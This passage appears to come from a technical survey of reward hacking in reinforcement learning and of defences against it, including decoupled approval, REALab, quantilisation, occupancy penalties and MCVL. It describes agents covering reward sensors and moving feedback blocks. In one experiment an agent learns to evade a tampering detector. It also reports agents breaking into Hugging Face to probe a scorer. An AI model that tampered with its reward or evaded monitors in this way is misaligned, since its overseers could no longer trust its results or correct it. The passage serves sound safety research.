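Whether such an agent plans for changes to its reward function should depend on its update rule. If it learns the value of diamonds by Q-learning, the maximum in the target is computed as if the agent will keep pursuing diamonds after the word moves. If it learns from the actions it executes, the value reflects its later switch to rocks, so moving the word has a lower value. Everitt and colleagues similarly suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to the reward function, while some forms of Sarsa may take them into account.

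### Where the division blurs

Some agents use a model during training but not when they act. *Second Thoughts* (2026) contrasts planners that search at the moment of decision with Dreamer, which trains a policy on imagined sequences and then runs it without searching. Dyna, an older idea, uses a learned model to produce synthetic data for a model-free learner. Agents of both the Dreamer and Dyna kind still have to sample an exploit to learn it, but the sample can be imagined. They can settle on a false reward through thousands of imagined episodes before trying the behaviour once in reality.

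Conversely, training with a model-free rule can produce a policy that plans, as with the network that learned to follow a reward from one lever to another. A language model can reason in writing about how a grader works and choose its answer accordingly. What it learned from text serves as a model of the grader, so it may first try an exploit because of that reasoning rather than by chance. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

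The designer of a planner can decide how it scores possible futures. If planning instead emerges inside a trained network, no code specifies the scoring. The network might score plans by expected reward, task completion or some mixture, and the update rule alone isn't enough to tell which. Steven Byrnes distinguishes built-in from emergent planning in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. Planning is part of the design of the model-based agents he considers, whereas a model-free agent may or may not come to plan, depending on the details of its network.

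### Whether planners seek reward

Turner argues that agents trained with model-free methods usually don't aim at reward, and Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion for planners. The agent Byrnes describes can't query the reward function about hypothetical cases, so it has to learn which parts of its world model are desirable. When a reward differs from the agent's prediction, an update gives credit to whatever the agent was considering at the time. That could be the reward signal itself, but it could equally be food, friendship or a finished job.

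Byrnes also thinks that explanations of a reward learned earlier have an advantage. A child learns that eating sweets predicts a certain reward and much later learns about the neural signals that accompany it. By then the sweets already predict the reward accurately, so no prediction error is left to make the signals desirable. In addition, if credit goes mainly to events just before an unexpected reward, the reward signal comes slightly too late to receive it. Byrnes therefore thinks that a planner may want reward among other things, but is less likely to want only reward. He still advises against controlling a robot with a literal reward button.

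By contrast, Seth Herd, who has published research on the neuroscience of human decision-making, thinks that people do optimise for predicted reward, but badly, because they picture a few striking outcomes and roughly average their rewards. Many people would refuse to enter a machine that simulated a perfectly enjoyable life. On Herd's account, this may be because the thought of abandoning their families is vivid enough to outweigh the pleasures they would gain. He expects a more capable planner to make fewer such errors and therefore to pursue future reward more strictly than people do.

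Both argue from theory and human behaviour. Their disagreement is clearer if the machine has always worked and then learns from a manual that a sensor produces its reward. On Byrnes's account, the manual improves the machine's model but doesn't automatically make covering the sensor desirable, because the machine already predicted the reward for work correctly. Herd's planner would add up the predicted rewards and cover the sensor. If Byrnes's machine ever covered the sensor by accident, the unexpected reward of 5 would make doing so more desirable, as it would for a model-free learner. They therefore differ mainly about exploits that the agent knows of but has not yet tried. Which of them is right about a particular system could depend on whether its reward model, trained on ordinary episodes, can also predict the reward for tampering.

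The table compares the agents, assuming that each can learn from new data.

| Agent | What it must sample | Errors it can exploit | What corrects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free learner | The exploit itself, often enough to reinforce it | Errors in the observed reward | A repaired reward channel, followed by new episodes |
| Planner that predicts the reward signal | Enough experience for its model to predict the exploit | Errors in the observed reward, and rewards that exist only in its model | New episodes for the model's errors, a repaired reward channel for the rest |
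| Planner with a learned reward model | Enough experience to predict states, and judgements of some of them | Overrated states and wrongly predicted ones | New judgements and new episodes |
| Planner that uses the current reward function | Enough experience to predict states, and access to the function | Flaws in the function, false inputs to it and wrongly predicted states | A corrected function, reliable inputs and new episodes, though an agent that plans for changes may avoid the correction |
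| Policy trained on imagined episodes | The exploit in imagination, with real episodes to train the model | Errors in the model and in the rewards it predicts | New real episodes for the model, a repaired reward channel for the rest |
| Policy that learned to plan through model-free training | Possibly no example of the exploit, if earlier training taught it how the scorer works | Flaws in the scorer that it can infer | A repaired scorer and further training |

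## Defences in the data, the feedback and the update

A model-free agent chooses actions, receives feedback, stores the results and updates its policy, and designers can intervene at any of these points to keep a false reward from producing a learned habit. The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupt rewards implies that every defence needs something besides the observed reward, such as a second source of feedback, a trusted earlier policy or a limit on how common false rewards are.

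### Reports from other states

If a sensor is covered, an agent that learns about it only from its own readings can't discover that they are false. Everitt and colleagues proposed a remedy, decoupled reinforcement learning, in the 2017 paper that introduced the corrupt reward model. In each state $s$, the agent receives a report on the reward of a randomly chosen state $s'$, which may differ from $s$. The report is blank if $s'$ is unobservable from $s$. A corrupt state can falsify any report the agent receives in that state, but not the reports the agent receives in other states.

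Suppose that at most $q$ states are corrupt and that designers have made certain states completely safe. Everitt and colleagues proved that the agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states. An observation from a safe state is always correct. Among observations from $2q+1$ states, at most $q$ are false, so the majority is correct.

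Two states can be enough if their reports agree. In the earlier two-state example, the agent couldn't tell whether one of its readings was false. If each state instead reports the rewards of both states, and both reports give them as 0 and 1, the reports could be false only if both states were corrupt. At most one is, so the reports are true. If the reports disagreed, the agent would need a third source.

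The proof lets the agent wander at random until it has collected every report. The expected time is at most

$$4D\,|\mathcal A|^{2D}\,|\mathcal S|^3$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ and $|\mathcal S|$ are the numbers of actions and states, and $D$ is the expected number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart, by the best route. For a five-by-five grid with four actions, this is about $2\times10^{15}$ steps. A better explorer would need far fewer, so the bound shows only that the time is finite.

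Ordinary reinforcement learning fails the condition if any state might be corrupt, because the only source of information about each state's reward is that state itself. An agent that infers rewards from a supervisor's actions does somewhat better, but it learns mainly about states that are a few steps away. Everitt and colleagues favour having the agent learn values from stories, which can describe any state and are available in many places, or having a person evaluate situations carefully while the agent is back in the lab.

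The majority vote works only if errors depend on where the agent is. If a supervisor mistakenly believes that covering the sensor is good, the agent receives the same wrong feedback everywhere. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that their assumption suits faulty sensors better than irrational or biased people.

### Scoring an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into practical learning algorithms. The agents learn from approval, a supervisor's score for how good an action is, including its later consequences. Since the score already accounts for those consequences, the agent maximises it one step at a time, with $\gamma = 0$.

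At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It executes one, $a$, and asks the supervisor about the other, the query $k$. Only the query receives credit for the score. Let $h(s,k)$ be the supervisor's honest score and $c_{s'}$ the amount that tampering adds to it, which depends on the state $s'$ that the executed action led to. The policy-gradient version makes the update

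$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,[\,h(s,k) + c_{s'}\,]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

Because $a$ and $k$ are independent, the average contribution of the tampering is the average of $c_{s'}$ times the average of the gradient term, and the average of the gradient term is zero. The tampering therefore does not change the expected update.

Suppose the machine is at the sensor, the supervisor's honest scores are 1 for Leave and 0 for Cover, and covering the sensor adds 5 to any score the machine receives. If the machine received scores only for the actions it took, Cover would average 5 and Leave 1. With decoupled approval, if the machine covers the sensor half the time, the bonus averages 2.5 whether the query is about Cover or Leave. Cover then averages 2.5 and Leave 3.5, which preserves the supervisor's preference for Leave.

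The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to every query. If the covered sensor instead shows 5 regardless of the score, the average is 2.5 for Cover and 3 for Leave. Leave still ranks higher, but the difference has halved, and it would vanish if the machine covered the sensor every time. An action that raises only its own score is a worse problem. For example, a personal assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is helpful. Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption too strong for many real settings, though they suspect that the method would still work if such actions were rare enough.

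The Q-learning version needs a further correction. In a small example, the desired action has an approval of 1, and the tampering action has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the score. The executed action and the query are independent given the current policy, but the policy changes during training. When the policy favours tampering, the agent tampers more and asks about tampering more, so those queries coincide with inflated scores. The estimates therefore favour tampering on almost all steps, although no query affects its own score. Krueger and colleagues' Q-learner failed in the prisoner's dilemma for a similar reason.

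The correction divides the step size by the probability of the query, so every query has the same expected step size. In 98 of 100 runs with random initial estimates, the corrected learner preferred the desired action at least 80% of the time. The uncorrected learner did so in 15 runs, and Q-learning from scores for its own actions did so in none.

### Tampering with blocks

Most simulators can't test such methods, because the agent has no way to interfere with its reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents a three-dimensional world in which feedback reaches the agent only through physical objects. Two blocks store a number as the distance between them, and the agent can push or carry them like any other object. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies all later ones.

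In the main task, each small apple gives a true reward of 1. A large apple behind a locked door gives 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Receives true rewards directly, not through the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |
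| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards and a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The first agent gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is a baseline for accidents. Kumar and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison because they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from clumsiness. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matches the baseline.

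Most of the improvement in return comes from approval without decoupling. With $\gamma = 0$, an agent has no incentive to head for the blocks, so it tampers only when collecting apples happens to bring it close to them. On a second task, where the supervisor also penalised tampering, all the approval agents tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. The evidence for decoupling therefore comes from the first task, with two training runs per agent, and from small artificial problems. On 1,000 randomly generated problems of this kind, the policy-gradient agent succeeded on all of them with decoupling and on 35% without it.

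The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network trained on the true rewards, and training took roughly 100 million steps. People couldn't give that much feedback, and they would find it harder to score actions the agent doesn't take, because they would have to imagine the consequences. Uesato and colleagues suggest that approval would be more natural for large actions, such as choosing where a robot should go, than for individual motor commands.

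The tampering detector was a network trained on examples of tampering and honest behaviour. It ended the episode when it estimated the probability of tampering at more than 50%. It caught every episode with tampering when tested on an ordinary agent that it had not been trained on. But an agent trained against the detector learned to alternate between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without triggering it in 46% of episodes. The detector had become part of the observed reward, and the agent found its errors as it would those of any other reward model. Uesato and colleagues point out that designers could instead use a detector to decide whether to deploy an agent, though an agent that had already learned to evade the detector would pass.

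### Choosing at random among good options

Designers who can't get better feedback can still make an agent pursue the observed reward less aggressively. A quantilising agent picks at random from the options whose observed reward is high enough. In its simplest form, described by Everitt and colleagues, it visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, picks one at random and stays there.

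For the earlier table of ten states, the rule's recommended threshold with two corrupt states is about 0.55, so the agent chooses among states 6 to 10. If the readings in states 1 and 10 are false, its average true reward is 0.62, compared with 0.1 for an agent that goes to the highest reading. If all the readings are right, it averages 0.8, while the other agent gets 1.

The general guarantee requires high true rewards to be common and the agent to be able to stay in any state. At least $(1-\delta)|\mathcal S|$ states then reach the threshold, and at most $q$ of them are corrupt. The best threshold is $\delta = 1-\sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|}$, which limits the regret per step to

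$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{q}{|\mathcal S|}}\right)^2$$

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the limit is about 0.06. An agent that maximises observed reward can lose nearly 1 under the same conditions.

The randomness helps because false reward readings tend to be in the states a maximiser would choose. If they were scattered at random, the randomness would not help. The agent also has to randomise over states rather than actions. Suppose one action leads to an uncorrupted state and 99 lead to a corrupt one. When an $\epsilon$-greedy agent explores, it nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, because it chooses randomly among actions. A quantilising agent chooses randomly between the two states, so it goes to each half the time.

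Everitt and colleagues tested the method in a 25-tile grid. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. The last row shows the average an agent would get by choosing evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
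|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with softmax exploration | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.2$ | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.5$ | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.8$ | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Even choice | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

With two or four goals, the quantilising agents did about as well as an even choice would. With one goal, agents with the two higher thresholds did much worse than that, and $\delta = 0.8$ was hardly better than softmax exploration. Results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.45, because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays there. The regret guarantee doesn't apply to this grid, where most tiles have a low reward.

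In most tasks an agent can't collect reward by standing still, so it would have to choose among policies. Choosing at random from the high-scoring ones isn't enough, because many may collect their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a version of the agent that chooses among policies supported by different sets of states, but it has to evaluate every policy first, and they call it unsuitable for practical use.

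Quantilisation also fails when exploits outnumber good options. If a language model can't solve a problem, every answer that scores highly may be an exploit, and choosing among them at random is no safer than picking the highest-scoring one. Quantilisation is more promising in the boat race, where circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so an agent willing to give up that much reward could choose from a wide range of winning policies.

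### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

A penalty on policy change subtracts from the observed reward an amount that grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy. For a language model, the reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning. The standard penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead compares their occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there.

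The difference between a penalty on actions and a penalty on occupancy matters when one action has lasting effects. Suppose an agent takes a single unusual turn into a lagoon and then steers normally for 1,000 steps. A penalty on actions applies only to the turn, whereas a penalty on occupancy applies to all the time the agent spends where the reference policy rarely went.

Laidlaw and colleagues also replace the KL divergence with the $\chi^2$ divergence. For a new distribution $\pi$ and a reference $\pi_0$, this is

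$$\chi^2 = \sum_x \frac{[\pi(x)-\pi_0(x)]^2}{\pi_0(x)}$$

The choice matters if the reward errors are heavy-tailed, because Kwa and colleagues showed that a KL penalty can fail in that case. In their example, raising the probability of a greatly overrated output from one in a million to 1% added only 0.08 to the KL divergence. The same change adds 100 to $\chi^2$.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the average error by at most $\sigma_e\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy. Here the bound is ten standard deviations, about what the policy gained. A limit on $\chi^2$ therefore limits how much the agent can gain from errors, which a limit on KL doesn't do. The bound gives no protection if the tail is so heavy that the standard deviation is infinite.

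The same inequality gives a guarantee about true reward. Let $r$ be the correlation between observed and true reward under the reference policy, and measure gains in standard deviations. If $r$ is positive, then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{observed gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

With $r = 0.8$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, an observed gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, but an observed gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any true gain, because the lower bound is negative. The reference policy therefore has to visit enough good and bad situations for the correlation to be informative, and designers have to know roughly what the correlation is.

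Occupancy is hard to calculate in large environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence with a second network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. In environments with misspecified rewards from Pan and colleagues' study, penalties on occupancy led to higher true reward than penalties on actions, and $\chi^2$ was less sensitive than KL to the strength of the penalty.

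Two studies of language models described earlier allow a rough comparison between penalising changes to the policy and collecting new feedback. When Wang and colleagues' Qwen and Llama models were penalised for departing from the starting policy, their gold scores stayed close to their peak, but some policies still stopped answering most factual questions. In the simulation of iterated RLHF, retraining the reward model reduced exploitation but didn't end it. The studies measured different things, so they don't show which method is better. They suggest that a penalty slows the drift towards overrated answers, while new judgements can correct some of the overrating.

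A penalty can also hold back legitimate improvement. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, by Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, tests in four gridworlds whether any penalty strength would rank the best honest policy above both the exploit and the reference policy, which is safe but imperfect.

Suppose the observed return is 10 for the reference policy, 20 for the honest policy and 100 for the exploit, and that divergence from the reference is 2 for the honest policy and 4 for the exploit. No penalty on divergence makes the honest policy score highest, because it beats the reference only if the penalty is below 5 per unit and beats the exploit only if the penalty is above 40.

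Opryshko and colleagues found many such conflicts. With softmax policies over the learned values, a suitable penalty existed in all ten seeds of one gridworld and in no seed of the other three. With $\epsilon$-greedy policies, it existed in 0% to 60% of seeds, depending on the gridworld and the divergence. The test compares only three policies, so penalised training might still find a fourth that improves on the reference without hacking. The researchers were also proposing a competing method. Still, the conflict arises whenever an exploit yields far more reward than the intended behaviour and isn't much further from the reference.

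### Screening each sample

Their own method, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), tries to keep exploits out of the agent's data. It works with off-policy learners that store past transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. For each new transition, it follows these steps:

1. The agent compares the reward with its reward model's prediction. If they nearly agree, it stores the transition without further checks.
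2. Otherwise, it trains two copies of itself for the same number of updates, one with the new transition and one without.
3. It runs both resulting policies in a transition model, from the same starting states, and scores them with its current reward model and value estimates.
4. If the policy trained with the transition scores lower, the agent discards the transition and resets the environment. Otherwise, it stores the transition.

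This check applies current-reward-function optimisation to the choice of what to learn. It also adds model-based evaluation to a model-free learner, because it uses a model to compare two futures, as a planner does, while the agent's ordinary updates never use a predicted state.

Suppose the machine has learned from doing the work and then covers the sensor by chance. The sensor reads 5, but the machine's reward model predicts 0. The copy that learns from this transition starts covering the sensor and scores 0, while the other copy keeps working and scores 1. The machine therefore discards the transition, and the 5 never enters its estimates. This defence depends on the reward model predicting close to 0 for a covered sensor.

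The guarantee depends on how accurately the agent estimates returns. If its estimate of any relevant policy's return is within $e$ of the true return, the method rejects every transition that would lower the true return by more than $2e$ and never rejects one that would raise the true return by more than $2e$. The factor of two arises because the errors in the two scores can have opposite signs. The guarantee covers one decision at a time, so small losses could in principle accumulate over many accepted transitions.

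With exact dynamics, the error satisfies

$$e \le \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,e_R + \gamma^n e_Q$$

where $n$ is the number of simulated steps and $e_R$ and $e_Q$ are the largest errors of the reward model and the value estimates. The gridworld experiments used $\gamma = 0.95$ and $n = 30$, for which the bound is about $15.7\,e_R + 0.21\,e_Q$. Because $e_R$ is the largest error anywhere, one badly overrated exploit is enough to make the guarantee useless. In practice the two copies share many of the same errors, which partly cancel.

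Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten seeds each.

| Task | Intended behaviour | Source of false reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upwards | A cell that gives +5 when the agent moves the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a punishment cell | No punishment when the supervisor is away |
| Tomato Watering | Water plants that dry out | A bucket that makes every cell look like a watered plant |
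| Rocks and Diamonds | Collect diamonds, not rocks | A switch that changes the reward per rock from −1 to +10 |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | +50 for holding the arm in a small region for 15 steps |
| Ant | Walk forwards | A sensor fault at high speed and high contact force |
| HalfCheetah | Run forwards | A sensor fault at high speed with the front close to the ground |

The unprotected learners exploited the false rewards. In every task, agents using MCVL achieved final true performance comparable to that of agents trained directly on the true reward. In a version of Box Moving where collecting the +5 reward did not interfere with the task, MCVL accepted every transition, so it doesn't simply reject unfamiliar rewards.

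These results depend on seed data without exploits. For the gridworlds, the researchers built safe versions with the exploit removed. For the robots, random behaviour was enough because it rarely triggered the false rewards. In Box Moving, all the runs avoided the exploit after 300 training steps on the safe version, but without this training the method did no better than its unprotected base learner. Changes between the safe and full versions can also make the method less reliable. When the researchers increased the number of supervisors on screen from one to ten, a purely visual change, it detected exploits less consistently.

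In the tomato task, the researchers supplied a transition model that tracked the real plants, because a model that predicted the agent's false observations would have scored the exploit highly. The method then avoided the bucket, but the researchers had already solved the delusion box part of the problem by supplying that model. Most of the other tests also used the true dynamics for scoring. In Box Moving, a model learned from 50 episodes of random behaviour worked equally well.

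The check has to forecast the policy more than one update ahead. A variant that compared the policy before and after a single update was unreliable, because one update barely changes behaviour. By the time the policy did change, the value estimates were already higher for the exploit. In the gridworlds, each check therefore took 10,000 extra learning updates and 1,200 simulated steps. Checking only surprising rewards limited the total computation, but training the robots still took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

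It also does not protect against flaws that the reward model learned from the seed data. If the boat-racing reward model has learned to reward hitting targets, the agent will accept a transition that leads to more circling because it raises the score.

An alternative that needs much less computation was often as good. Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the seed data and let the agent learn from its predictions, accepting every transition. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly in Absent Supervisor, where nine of ten seeds did worse than the worst seed trained on the true reward. It also failed in Tomato Watering, but MCVL was given the transition model there, so the comparison isn't fair. The best evidence that the check is worth the extra computation therefore comes from one gridworld, Absent Supervisor.
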